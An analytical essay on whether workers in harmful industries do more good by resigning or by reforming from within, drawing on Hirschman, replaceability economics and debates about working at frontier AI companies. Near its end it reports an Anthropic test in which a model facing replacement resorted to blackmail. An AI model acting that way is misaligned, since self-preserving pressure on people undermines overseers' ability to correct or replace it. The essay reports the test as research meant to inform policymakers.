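# Leaving a harmful industry or reforming it from within: which produces more change?

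## Exit, voice and loyalty: the choices and how to compare them

Workers who come to believe that their industry does serious harm can resign, or they can stay and try to change what their employer does. Customers can stop buying and investors can sell their shares, or they can stay and complain. Physicists in weapons laboratories, engineers in nuclear power, scientists at tobacco and oil companies, and foreign firms doing business in apartheid South Africa have all faced this choice. Some employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) now face it too, because they think the technology they build could end in catastrophe.

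Some people leave because they do not want to take part in something wrong, whether or not their leaving changes the company. But much of the argument about leaving or staying is about what the company did, after people left or objected, that it would not have done anyway. Much of the vocabulary for that question comes from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a short 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman.

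### Hirschman's three terms

Hirschman began by observing that the performance of firms, public services and governments sometimes declines, and he asked what makes them recover. Economists of his day credited competition, reasoning that dissatisfied customers go elsewhere, revenue falls, and managers fix the problem. Political scientists looked at complaints, votes and protests. Hirschman thought each discipline had only part of the explanation. His example of the economist's bias was Milton Friedman, who favoured school vouchers because they would let parents express their views "directly" by moving their children to another school. Hirschman remarked that someone less well trained in economics might think the direct way to express a view is to express it.

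*Exit* means ending one's relation with an organisation by resigning, ceasing to buy or selling shares. *Voice* means trying to change the organisation by objecting, petitioning, voting or protesting, and people can do this from inside or outside. The two look like this in ordinary life:

| | Exit | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | A nurse resigns from a clinic that skips safety checks | The nurse reports the skipped checks to the clinic's board |
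| Customer | A family moves its savings to another bank | The family writes to the bank about its fees |
| Investor | A saver sells shares in a mining company | The saver votes against the directors at the annual meeting |

*Loyalty* is the attachment that makes a person put off exit. A teacher with twenty years at a school will put up with a bad headteacher longer than a newcomer would. The teacher may use that time to organise the staff or keep quiet out of affection for the school, so loyalty can allow more time for voice but can also discourage it.

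Several important responses to harmful industries are forms of exit, voice or both. *Reform from within* means staying in order to change policies or do the work more safely, as when an accountant remains at a lax firm to tighten its audits. *Open refusal* means keeping the job but openly declining a particular task. In a *threat to leave*, one or more people say they will resign unless the employer meets a stated condition. This is a form of voice, but its force comes from the possibility of exit. *Divestment* is exit by investors, who sell or refuse to hold a company's shares or bonds because of its conduct.

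Hirschman put the boycott on the border between exit and voice. Boycotters stop buying, but they say they are doing it to change a policy, and they usually promise to come back once the company gives way. That promise, which a shopper who just switches brands doesn't make, gives the company something to gain by conceding.

Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the reprint of a 1974 essay that shares the book's title, argued that people are more likely to speak up than leave when the complaint is about public harm. Customers drift away from food that starts to taste worse or cars that are ugly, but people speak up when the food turns out to be a health hazard or the cars are unsafe. Complaining takes time and effort, and since everyone enjoys a better policy once somebody has won it, each person is tempted to leave the work to others. But the American student protests of 1970, after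 the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, persuaded Hirschman that people who care enough about a public matter may find taking part rewarding in itself. This argument concerns how often people speak up, though, and they can do so a great deal with very little effect.

### How exit and voice act on each other

The most influential part of the 1970 book concerns a case in which neither response worked. In the 1960s, Nigeria's state railway was losing traffic to trucks, even for peanuts, a bulky cargo that had to travel some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. Railways should easily win that kind of business. The railway stayed bad even though, on the usual economic view, competition from the trucks should have forced it to improve.

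In Hirschman's explanation, the shippers who minded delay and damage the most were the first to switch to trucks. Their departure reduced the railway's revenue, but the loss did not frighten its managers because the railway could draw on public money. The shippers who left were also the ones who would have fought hardest for a better railway if there had been no trucks. Those who remained cared less or had less influence.

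When a product's price rises, the first customers to leave are those who valued it least. When its quality falls and a better alternative exists, perhaps at a higher price, the first to leave are often those who valued quality most. Similarly, when an employer's conduct worsens, the employees who care most about that conduct may be the first to resign. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people, 50 of whom would openly oppose a dangerous practice. If 30 of the 50 resign, the company loses 3 per cent of its staff and 60 per cent of its internal opposition.

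Managers may even be glad to see critics leave. Hirschman thought Fidel Castro let as many opponents as possible leave Cuba because he wanted little dissent but did not want an all-powerful secret police. A company has gentler reasons for letting its critics leave, but the effect on internal debate could be similar.

Three studies offer limited support for the idea that people speak up less when they can leave. Hirschman cited a study of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that provinces with higher emigration had a lower socialist vote and less labour militancy. But the study attributed the difference to patterns of land tenure, so emigration may have been only part of the cause. Hirschman also cited a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, which found black residents more likely than white residents of similar status to respond to neighbourhood problems with political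 action. He attributed this to housing segregation, which made it harder for them to move away. *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* (Dowding and John, 2008) reports an online survey of British residents about their local services. People with no outside option were more likely to complain than people who had one, and the more alert users were more likely to move from public to private services. The paper calls this "some evidence" that a trade-off might exist, which seems right for the first round of one survey. None of these studies is about employees, who have more to lose by complaining than residents do when they complain about local services.

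Exit does not always weaken voice. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) examines the East German revolution of 1989. For most of the state's forty years, people had experienced leaving and protesting as alternatives, but that year mass flight to the West and mass demonstrations at home grew together and jointly brought down the regime.

Hirschman argued that the option of leaving makes people less willing to develop their voice but makes that voice more effective when they do use it. A manager has more reason to listen to an engineer who could be working elsewhere next month. The threat of leaving carries weight only if the manager believes it and the company would lose something by the departure, so it is weak when an employee would never leave or could be replaced in a week. In Hirschman's theory, moderate loyalty helps because management knows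 that a moderately loyal member can leave, but the member is slow to do so and has time to use voice first.

People who cannot credibly threaten to leave can still have power. Hirschman pointed to the Democratic Party's nomination of George McGovern for president in 1972. The party's left wing had no other party to go to, so by the logic of exit, the leadership could have ignored it. It won the nomination because its members, with nowhere else to go, put unusual energy into voice. The example only partly applies to companies, because party members vote on the candidate, while employees mostly have no vote on strategy.

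Hirschman argued that full exit is impossible where an organisation's output affects everyone, because people who stop helping to produce it still have to live with it. For harmful industries, this further complication may be the most important. A customer who gives up on a bad restaurant is rid of the problem, but a parent who moves a child from a failing public school still lives in a town full of its pupils. An engineer who leaves an arms manufacturer is in the parent's position. If effects are what matter, the engineer's question is whether the company will behave worse without them, even if they feel better outside. Hirschman applied this reasoning to government officials who stay in office under policies they oppose, and he had mixed feelings about the result.

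Hirschman's framework needs one adjustment to fit this subject. He wrote about organisations in decline, which have got worse at something their members want them to do well. Everyone would welcome their recovery. A cigarette company that sells more cigarettes every year is not in decline, and its managers may see a wave of resignations as a recruitment problem rather than a sign of a fault in the product. Some critics also want the company to shrink or close, so for them the loss of able staff, which Hirschman counted as a danger, could be the purpose of leaving.

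### Quiet exits, public exits and moves between companies

Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, a detailed critique of the internal logic of Hirschman's book, argued that a discontented person makes two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. Hirschman had often written as if the person picks either exit or voice. The two decisions give four possibilities. Hirschman's standard cases are staying and objecting, and leaving without a word. A person can also stay and say nothing, which is probably what most uneasy employees do most of the time, or leave and speak. The last possibility includes *public resignation*, in which a person leaves and states openly that the organisation's conduct is the reason.

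The difference matters because managers learn little from a silent departure, and outsiders learn even less. Hirschman contrasted the rich detail that voice supplies with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". If a resignation letter mentions only new opportunities, the employer cannot tell whether the employee objected to the company's products or to the commute.

People who exit can also go to different places. In *Exit, voice and loyalty*, Dowding, John and colleagues (2000) reviewed three decades of work on the framework and found the results somewhat disappointing, given how good the original idea was. They attributed this to the framework being less simple than it looks, and asked researchers to distinguish the kinds of exit and voice before testing anything. Dowding and John did this in a later survey. They treated moving to another town, switching from a public to a private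 service, and switching between public services as different kinds of exit, and private complaints, voting and joint campaigning as different kinds of voice.

For workers, the most important distinction is between leaving a company and leaving its industry. When a chemist moves from one cigarette maker to another, the industry has as many chemists as before. The 1970 book described the same pattern among customers. If several firms are equally unsatisfactory and dissatisfied buyers move among them, each firm gains customers about as fast as it loses them, and none notices that anything is wrong. Moves between companies can still do good if one employer behaves better and the others have to compete with it for staff. Leaving the industry removes the person's skill from it, at least until someone else fills the post, and usually their inside knowledge and influence too.

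### What counts as more change

Suppose a chemical company discharges solvent into a river and its employees protest. The company might stop the discharge at that one plant, which reverses a single decision. It might go further and adopt a lasting policy, a written rule for all its plants that binds even managers who were not there for the protest. Neither change guarantees less solvent in the country's rivers, because customers may move their orders to a cheaper competitor that still dumps. The industry's total harm is therefore a separate measure, and it is much harder to reduce. The protest might also help bring about a new law, which would bind the competitor and companies where nobody protested.

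Change at one of these levels neither requires nor guarantees change at another. A government can pass a law and never enforce it, and an industry's harm can fall because a cleaner process became cheaper, even if no policy changed. People also seek change at different levels. Employees who sign a petition usually want to change one decision. A former employee who testifies to a legislature is trying to get a law passed, and may have given up on changing the company. So two people can agree on what happened after a protest but disagree about whether it worked, because one counts the cancelled contract and the other counts the fact that a rival picked it up.

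Either choice can also produce change for the worse. A company may become more reckless after its cautious employees resign, and a respected scientist who stays may reassure regulators who would otherwise have examined the company more closely.

### Why it is hard to say what caused a change

A protest changed a company's conduct only if the company would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe that *counterfactual*. Observers can see that people objected and the company then did something different, but several other pressures were usually at work in the same months.

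East Germany in 1989 shows how hard it is to separate the effects of exit and voice. Emigration and demonstrations rose together, and each probably encouraged the other. The Soviet Union also declined to send troops to save the regime. If none of these would have been enough alone, there may be no good way to say what share of the outcome was due to emigration. Corporate cases are smaller but present the same problem. A company that drops a project after a staff revolt may also have faced bad press, a nervous customer and losses on the project.

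How a company responds to protest can also affect whether its employees resign. Dowding and John expected people to turn to exit when voice has failed and to keep using voice where it works. If employees behave the same way, resignations on principle will cluster at the companies that were least responsive to protest. A simple comparison would then show little change after resignations and more after internal protest, even if the two were equally effective under equal conditions. Dowding and John wanted surveys that follow the same people over time for this sort of reason, but hardly any exist for employees of harmful industries.

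The record of past cases is skewed towards successful protests. Journalists and campaigners retell the protest that preceded a company's retreat, while the far more numerous protests that led nowhere get a news item or nothing. A list of famous cases will therefore overstate the success rate of whatever tactic it illustrates. The effects of quiet reform from within are hard to count at all. A manager who talks a board out of a dangerous product may leave no trace, because the product never appears. But a manager who achieved nothing can claim to have prevented something worse, and outsiders have no way to check.

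The measured effect of a protest also depends on when it is assessed. Companies make concessions under pressure and can withdraw them when the pressure lifts, often with less publicity than the original announcement received. A count made in the month of the concession will include it as a success. If the company resumes the work three years later, the protest stopped the work for three years, which may be very valuable but is not a lasting policy.

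Some evidence is still much better than the mere fact that a company retreated after a protest. Internal documents or testimony can show what reasons managers gave at the time, before they had settled on a public explanation. Similar companies that faced no protest show roughly what would have happened without one. If they made the same change in the same year, the protest probably explains little. The case that protest mattered is stronger if the company gave up something valuable it had been fighting to keep, since few companies do that without pressure. Researchers can also check whether the work stopped or moved to another supplier.

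## If someone else would take the job: replaceability and complicity

The most common argument against leaving a harmful industry is that someone else will take the job. *Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one left or never joined, and the argument from it runs like this:

1. If a worker leaves, the employer will fill the post.
2. The successor will do about the same work, with about the same results.
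3. So the industry will do about as much harm as before, and leaving changes little.

The replaceability argument applies to turning down a job as well as to resigning from one. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill first used it to show that good careers do less good than they seem to. A graduate called Sophie might save ten lives a week as a charity worker. But many people want charity jobs, and if the next candidate would have saved nine, Sophie's career choice saves only one additional life a week.

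MacAskill then applied the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie turns down an engineering job at a petrochemical company, someone else will take it, probably someone who cares less about carbon emissions than she does. So nobody is worse off if she accepts, and if she gives much of her salary to good charities, some people are better off. MacAskill extended this argument to many careers in oil, arms and finance, but not to hit men or concentration camp guards. He gave Oskar Schindler as a real example. Schindler managed factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

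Both examples depend on something besides replaceability. Sophie's job does good because of her donations, and without them the argument shows only that she does no extra harm by taking it. Schindler's case fits the numbered argument even less well, because a replacement would have behaved very differently. He is a good example of why someone might stay in a terrible organisation when they are *not* replaceable.

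80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill helped to found, later backed away from the stronger versions of the argument. Its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) is partly an apology for sometimes suggesting that a worker's direct effect is close to zero, and for using that as a partial defence of harmful jobs. The argument shows that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. Even if the effect were halved, someone in a very harmful job could still do a lot of harm.

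### Will the employer fill the post?

A worker who leaves isn't always replaced. 80,000 Hours pointed out that an employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, and that organisations often say they struggle to hire. Some firms also don't have a fixed number of posts. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that hired everyone it could find who met its standard. When such a firm loses a trader, it has no suitable candidate in reserve, so it ends up with one fewer trader.

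Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in a comment under Kuhn's post. A firm has to set its hiring standard somewhere, and he expected the standard to fall slightly when people leave the field and rise when they join it, so over time even this kind of firm would partly make up for a departure. That seems right for a whole industry over several years, but it would do little to help a manager fill a vacancy within a month.

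The effect of resigning also depends on how long the post stays empty. Suppose a worker who adds 1 unit a year to a harmful industry's output resigns at the start of the year. The post is empty for a quarter, then goes to a slightly less able successor who adds 0.9 units a year. The industry loses 0.25 units during the empty quarter and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 units over the other three. The first year's loss is 0.325 units, about a third of what the worker would have produced. After that the loss is 0.1 units a year, so over five years it comes to 0.725 units out of 5. Whether this counts as "little" depends on how important the first year was, since a delay of a few months matters more to a company racing a competitor than to a cigarette company whose product hasn't changed for decades.

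In the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012), another founder of 80,000 Hours, criticised the simple comparison between a worker and a replacement because the replacement usually leaves another post, which someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. If an AI company replaces a departed engineer by hiring from a rival, the rival now has the vacancy. The industry recovers the loss only when someone joins from outside, giving up whatever they would otherwise have done. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, worried about this at universities, where the departure of professors and students for AI companies could deprive society of the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build.

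### How much employment falls when one worker leaves

Economists can account for the whole chain of replacements at once by estimating the change in the total number of jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* used the textbook supply and demand model to estimate how many jobs an industry gains when one person joins it. The answer is between zero and one, and the same model gives the effect of leaving.

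The result depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity, e_s, is the percentage increase in the number of people willing to do the work when pay rises by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity, e_d, is the percentage decrease in the number of workers employers want when pay rises by 1 per cent.

When one worker withdraws from an industry of N workers, employers compete for those who remain and pay rises by some small fraction p. Higher pay attracts e_s × p × N new people and persuades employers to do without e_d × p × N. Together these must make up for the one worker who left, so p × N equals 1/(e_s + e_d), and employment falls by

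e_d / (e_s + e_d).

If e_d is 0.5 and e_s is 1.5, one departure reduces employment by an average of 0.5/2 = 0.25 jobs. In an industry of 1,000 people, pay would rise by 0.05 per cent, which would attract 0.75 workers and eliminate 0.25 jobs. On these numbers, about one departure in four would lead an employer to cut a post, and the rest would leave the workforce the same size.

Economists rarely know the elasticities for a particular industry. Todd, replying to Kuhn, estimated that one person joining or leaving an industry usually changes the number of filled jobs by between 0.2 and 0.8. The effect is close to zero where a regulator or profession caps the number of places, as with medical training in Britain. 80,000 Hours guessed that it is below 0.5 in banking and consultancy, because people with similar skills can easily move in from other fields. It is probably above 0.5 in charities,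 whose workers are attached to the work and less likely to join or leave when pay changes.

The model assumes that an industry has many workers of roughly equal skill, which isn't true of rare specialists. Suppose 40 people in the world can do a certain job, and training another takes five years. If one leaves, higher pay can't add a qualified worker this year, so e_s is close to zero, the fraction is close to one, and the industry loses nearly a whole worker. It may lose even more output if the person who left was the best of the 40. Such scarcity also gives elite AI researchers bargaining power while they are still employed. The scarcity eases as more people train, so a specialist's departure matters most in the first few years.

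### Who takes the jobs that the scrupulous leave?

A successor may differ in conscience as well as skill. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) uses Swiss wage records and two laboratory experiments to study who does work that most people consider immoral.

Researchers asked people to rate industries from very moral to very immoral and compared the ratings with wages from 2010 to 2016. In the first set of 20 industries, which included weapons, tobacco and gambling, an industry one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) more immoral than another paid 14.8 per cent more, after allowing for differences such as age, experience and managerial duties. In a second set, chosen by research assistants who did not know the study's purpose and rated by a broadly representative sample of the population, the difference was 9.1 per cent. But lenders, for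 example, may pay well for reasons unrelated to conscience, so the experiments are better evidence of cause.

The 240 participants in the first experiment each began with a dice game in which lying paid more but could cost another player and a charity money. Sixty-six lied for gain, and the researchers classed the other 174 as more scrupulous. Groups of six then competed over 15 rounds to work as advisers for computer-run firms. In the neutral version, advisers recommended an option that earned the client money and paid for a child's malaria treatment. In the immoral version, they had to recommend the one option out of ten that earned the client nothing and took a treatment away, while assuring the client that it was the best. Everyone in the group could see photographs of who had taken which jobs.

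Scrupulous participants sought the immoral work 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the other participants. Nearly everyone sought the neutral work. Pay was on average 2.58 Swiss francs higher in the immoral markets than in the neutral ones, and firms in the immoral markets filled about 1.2 fewer jobs per round. Refusing therefore did some good, because the higher pay did not attract enough people to replace everyone who refused.

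The second experiment, with 354 participants, made the first premise of the replaceability argument true by design. Each market had exactly four harmful jobs per round, and computer players took any that people refused. Workers had to send Americans a false statement about gun violence and move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which most participants disliked. But they could give up 0.20 francs of pay to move 0.40 francs instead of 0.60. The computer players never did this, so someone who cared only about results had a reason to take the job.

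Many scrupulous participants still avoided the harmful work, giving up money to stay out of something that would happen anyway. They sought the work 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 96.8 per cent for the others, and were 21.5 percentage points less likely to be doing it in any given round. It paid about half a franc more than in a version where the job moved donations the other way.

Less scrupulous people mostly took their places. Across the harmful and beneficial versions of the job, less scrupulous workers chose the costlier, better option in 16 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for scrupulous workers. Yet people doing the harmful job chose that option about 17 percentage points more often than people doing the beneficial one. The researchers hadn't expected this and tentatively suggested that higher pay made generosity easier, or that people wanted to make up for having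 taken the job. Replacements in a harmful industry may care less than those who left, but they are not necessarily indifferent.

A less scrupulous successor can reverse the earlier calculation. Suppose the successor who produces 0.9 units a year also skips safety checks, so that each unit does 20 per cent more harm. The successor then does 1.08 units of harm a year, compared with 1 before. Because the job is empty for a quarter, harm in the first year is still 0.19 units lower, but in every later year it is 0.08 higher, which cancels the initial reduction during the fourth year. In a job with no discretion, the successor's conscience doesn't make this difference. The laboratory jobs allowed very little discretion and put only small sums at stake, so they can't show how large the effect would be for a senior engineer or researcher.

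### Does AI make departing researchers easier to replace?

When someone leaves a frontier AI company, AI may do some of the work their successor would have done. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that they used its model, Claude, to work outside their specialisms. Security staff used it to analyse unfamiliar code, and safety researchers used it to visualise their data. Colleagues who can do this can also cover more of a vacant post. According to The State of AI, the company reported that the amount of code its typical engineer merged per day grew eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

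The evidence on whether AI can replace a researcher outright is thinner. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests. By the summer Anthropic had a stronger, unreleased model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, where two earlier models had scored 54.8 and 50.3. That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't mean the model can do that percentage of a researcher's job.

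Jacob Coxon worked on making models more capable at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in 2026. Coxon told *New York Magazine* that researchers still had to give the AI ideas and point it in a direction, as relayed in Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026). Coxon feared that the research might start to escape human direction.

If AI can do 60 per cent of a departed researcher's work while the post is empty, the company loses 0.1 units instead of 0.25 during the vacant quarter in the earlier example. But when one person's ideas direct a lot of automated work, losing someone with unusually good ideas may set a company back more than it used to. Coding and routine experiments are probably becoming easier to cover, while the few people who choose what to work on remain hard to replace. If models also get good at choosing what to work on, those people will lose much of their leverage,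 so a researcher who hopes to slow a company down by leaving will probably have more effect now than later.

The employment formula becomes misleading here. If a company can easily use AI instead of people, its demand for researchers is very sensitive to pay, so e_d is large and each departure reduces employment by nearly one job. But the company may have replaced the person with software and kept its output the same. 80,000 Hours had warned that an industry's output is what ultimately matters, and that employment is only a rough guide to it.

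### Reasons to leave that do not depend on effects

Some people would want to leave even if they were sure a successor would do the same work. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George is a chemist who can't find work and has a family to support. He is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he deeply opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with much more zeal.

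If only consequences count, George should clearly take the job, since his family would have an income and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. George's opposition to such weapons is one of the commitments he lives by, and a theory that requires him to drop it whenever other people's plans make that useful leaves him with no integrity. Williams also held that people have a special responsibility for what they do, which is different from their responsibility for what others will do if they refuse.

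MacAskill accepted Williams's verdict on George but argued that most people choosing a career are not in George's position. Many have no deep commitment against oil or finance, and others may have misunderstood what their commitment requires. A climate campaigner who opposes petrochemical companies only because they damage the climate might feel that working for one would be a betrayal, but if taking the job would reduce the damage, the commitment is a reason to take it. MacAskill cited Friedrich Engels, who hated working at a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx's research.

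This is a good reply to people who object to an industry only because of its effects, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks developing nerve gas is wrong in itself, however slowly the work goes. 80,000 Hours gave a starker example. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, shooting the victim first is still wrong because it is murder, even though the victim would have died anyway.

Unlike the hitman, hardly any of the thousands of people who work in a typical harmful industry kill anyone directly, and each contributes only a small part. *Complicity* means sharing responsibility for a harm by contributing to it, even if one's own share made no difference. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz defended this idea in *Complicity* (2000) with the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent,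 and each crew could truthfully say its bombs made almost no difference. If responsibility depended on making a difference, no crew would be responsible for the firestorm. Kutz concluded that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it. On this view, an engineer who knowingly helps to build a dangerous weapon shares responsibility for it even if ten others had applied for the job.

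A consequentialist will ask what good it does to refuse a job if refusing makes nobody safer. Some partial answers are themselves consequentialist. 80,000 Hours mentioned that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to do the same. People can also have effects together that none of them has alone. With the elasticities used earlier, if 300 workers left, about 75 jobs would disappear, and perhaps more if willing successors began to run out. But these answers still depend on the effects of refusing, while Kutz's claim would hold even if the total effect were zero.

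Complicity also comes in degrees, and other considerations can outweigh it. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin discussed aid workers in the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide, where some of the killers were in control and took a share of the supplies. Workers who stayed helped the killers, but those who left abandoned refugees who needed food. Lepora and Goodin accepted that contributing to a wrong can sometimes be the best choice, though it still counts against the person who does it.

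The scrupulous participants in the second Swiss experiment behaved much as George would have, giving up pay to avoid a task that others would do anyway. If many employees of a harmful industry feel the same way, they will leave whether or not it helps, and people with fewer objections will take over whatever discretion the jobs allow. Someone who leaves to avoid complicity may be right to do so, but has to accept that a more zealous person will take the job, as in George's case.

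## Staying to influence decisions: the argument and its limits

Many people who stay in an industry they think harmful say they are there to use whatever discretion their job allows. They expect to argue for better decisions and doubt that a successor would. The argument needs four premises:

1. Insiders have access. They learn of decisions early enough to object, and they can reach the people who make them.
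2. Some of those decisions are open, so an employee's argument could change the outcome.
3. Insiders keep their independence. When the moment comes, they still disagree and are willing to show it.
4. They could not do more good somewhere else.

The argument can fail even if each premise is fairly plausible. Suppose a safety engineer at a chemical company has a 50 per cent chance of hearing about a dangerous plan in time, a 20 per cent chance of getting managers to listen, and a 50 per cent chance of still being willing to object after five years in the job. If these chances are independent, the engineer has a 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 per cent chance of stopping the plan. That may be well worth having if the plan could kill thousands of people, but the engineer still has to compare it with what they could do at a regulator.

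Some employees can do good without changing anyone's mind. An engineer who designs a better valve makes the plant safer even if the board never hears of it. Direct work like this requires access to the product and a company that will use the results. It is much of the case for working at AI companies, because they employ alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

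### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the fullest statement of the case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025). He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, and was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

He accepted much of what critics of the industry believe. He thought AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might play an important part in the disaster. He also thought a wiser world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with today's knowledge.

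Carlsmith was going to Anthropic mainly for the direct work, but he raised a good objection to it. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions do little to prevent that. He answered that obedient systems could also cause a catastrophe if their instructions had consequences nobody foresaw, and that the line between obeying and disobeying is often unclear. The document might also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he thought it plausible enough to try.

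Carlsmith then considered general objections to such a move, including that Anthropic may do more harm than good because it adds to the competitive pressure on its rivals, speeds up the technology and could release something disastrous. He thought the company did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. A frontier company can study the most capable models and publish the results, set safety practices for others to copy, and lobby for good regulation. But he was wary of counting on Anthropic to do these things at a crippling cost to its business. This seriously limits the argument, because the most important safety decisions may be expensive.

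He also argued that a person can do good at a company that does harm. By default, a new employee adds a little to whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one is harmful, but someone whose own work strongly counteracts the harm may be an exception. This rightly requires anyone claiming to be an exception to show it. However, his main evidence that some safety researchers are exceptions was his intuition about particular people he knew. That won't persuade anyone who doesn't share his intuition, or anyone who agrees with Kutz that people are responsible for a harm they take part in, whatever difference they make.

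Many people who want governments to slow or halt AI development think they can do more from outside AI companies, which have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but replied that a pause mostly provides time for research into making AI safe, which somebody still has to do. He added that a company can also promote restraint by publishing credible evidence of danger. Whether Anthropic promotes restraint depends partly on its lobbying, and Carlsmith thought he might well have pushed harder for regulation than the company had.

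Carlsmith had the least to say against the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. Safety researchers who work in one place may start to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer, while governments and nonprofits go short of people. Carlsmith accepted that he would be adding to the problem, because he thought Anthropic was the best place for his job. A hundred researchers could each truthfully say the same, and the field would still be too concentrated. Other AI companies would also have fewer employees to object from within.

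Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed on terms to protect his freedom to speak. Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could write about anything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. The arrangement seems to have worked so far. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Carlsmith posted two long essays and the transcript of a talk. He was also working at Anthropic when he published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which discusses how the world might hold AI back.

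These essays don't show whether Carlsmith could publish a damaging criticism of Anthropic itself. The company once used secret non-disparagement agreements, which he thought was bad, but it has since dropped them. He was also an established writer when he negotiated his terms, and a new graduate would have less to bargain with.

A job can change what people believe as well as what they say. Carlsmith had published his main views before joining Anthropic and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company. He refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. He also planned to live so that he could afford to resign or see his shares in the company lose value.

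The shares matter because deciding to halt a dangerous model could cost the people who make that decision a lot of money. When a reader questioned whether he should take the shares, Carlsmith decided to accept them for now, partly to fund donations and partly for his own security and family. Another Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares had never seemed to affect them when they argued for costly safety measures. This is weak evidence, because people often fail to notice what influences them. The shares might even help in internal arguments, because colleagues may listen more to someone who would lose money from their own proposal.

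Outsiders may also take a respected researcher's presence as a sign that a company is safe. Carlsmith wrote his essay partly to prevent this. In it, he said he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he believed Anthropic's staff typically were, and that he didn't endorse everything the company had done. Few new employees are so open about their doubts, and far more people will learn where he works than will read the essay.

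### What a company at the frontier can do

Carlsmith's case depends on Anthropic doing useful things that an organisation outside the race could not. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, described them in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, has a big financial stake in the company, and said he was not a neutral party.

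Karnofsky was most excited about three kinds of influence. A leading company can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to adopt. It can attract staff by being more responsible, so that rivals have to improve to recruit. It can also tell the world how powerful models behave in tests and in ordinary use. He thought a company could do all this much better if it had the most powerful or most popular models, so he wanted Anthropic to stay competitive.

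Karnofsky's model for cheap improvements was the campaign for cage-free eggs, which Open Philanthropy funded. Animal advocates asked grocers and fast-food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and a small protest was often enough to get a pledge. He said companies had kept perhaps half of their pledges, or more. He thought AI companies might adopt many measures that cost them little and reduce risk a lot, but that getting risk really low would require government policy.

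The comparison supports outside pressure at least as well as it supports working inside. Both the protesters and the advocates who worked out what to ask for were outsiders. Karnofsky's best reply would be that the equivalent standards for AI don't exist yet, and that people need access to frontier models to develop some of them. Access seems necessary for developing a method of blocking dangerous requests, which has to work on a real product without annoying its customers, but less obviously so for rules about publishing test results, which outsiders can write.

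Karnofsky also argued that withdrawing would change little, since he expected AI progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He told Wiblin that many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and would be delighted to see Anthropic drop out. Some critics instead see AI companies as caught in a race that all of them would like to slow down, which makes each company that keeps racing part of the problem.

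This applies the replaceability argument to a whole company, and it fits awkwardly with his praise of Anthropic. He said many people thought it had the best models in the world. If so, losing everyone who built them should set the field back noticeably, at least until competitors caught up. Karnofsky could answer that the delay would be short and that the remaining companies would be more reckless. How much the delay matters depends on how people would use a few extra months.

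There is some evidence that a company can inform the public in the way he described. Anthropic ran an experiment, set in a fictional office, in which a model facing replacement resorted to blackmail. A member of its alignment team, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), said the point was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. An outside group could have run a similar test, but a company's warning about its own product is harder to dismiss as ignorance.

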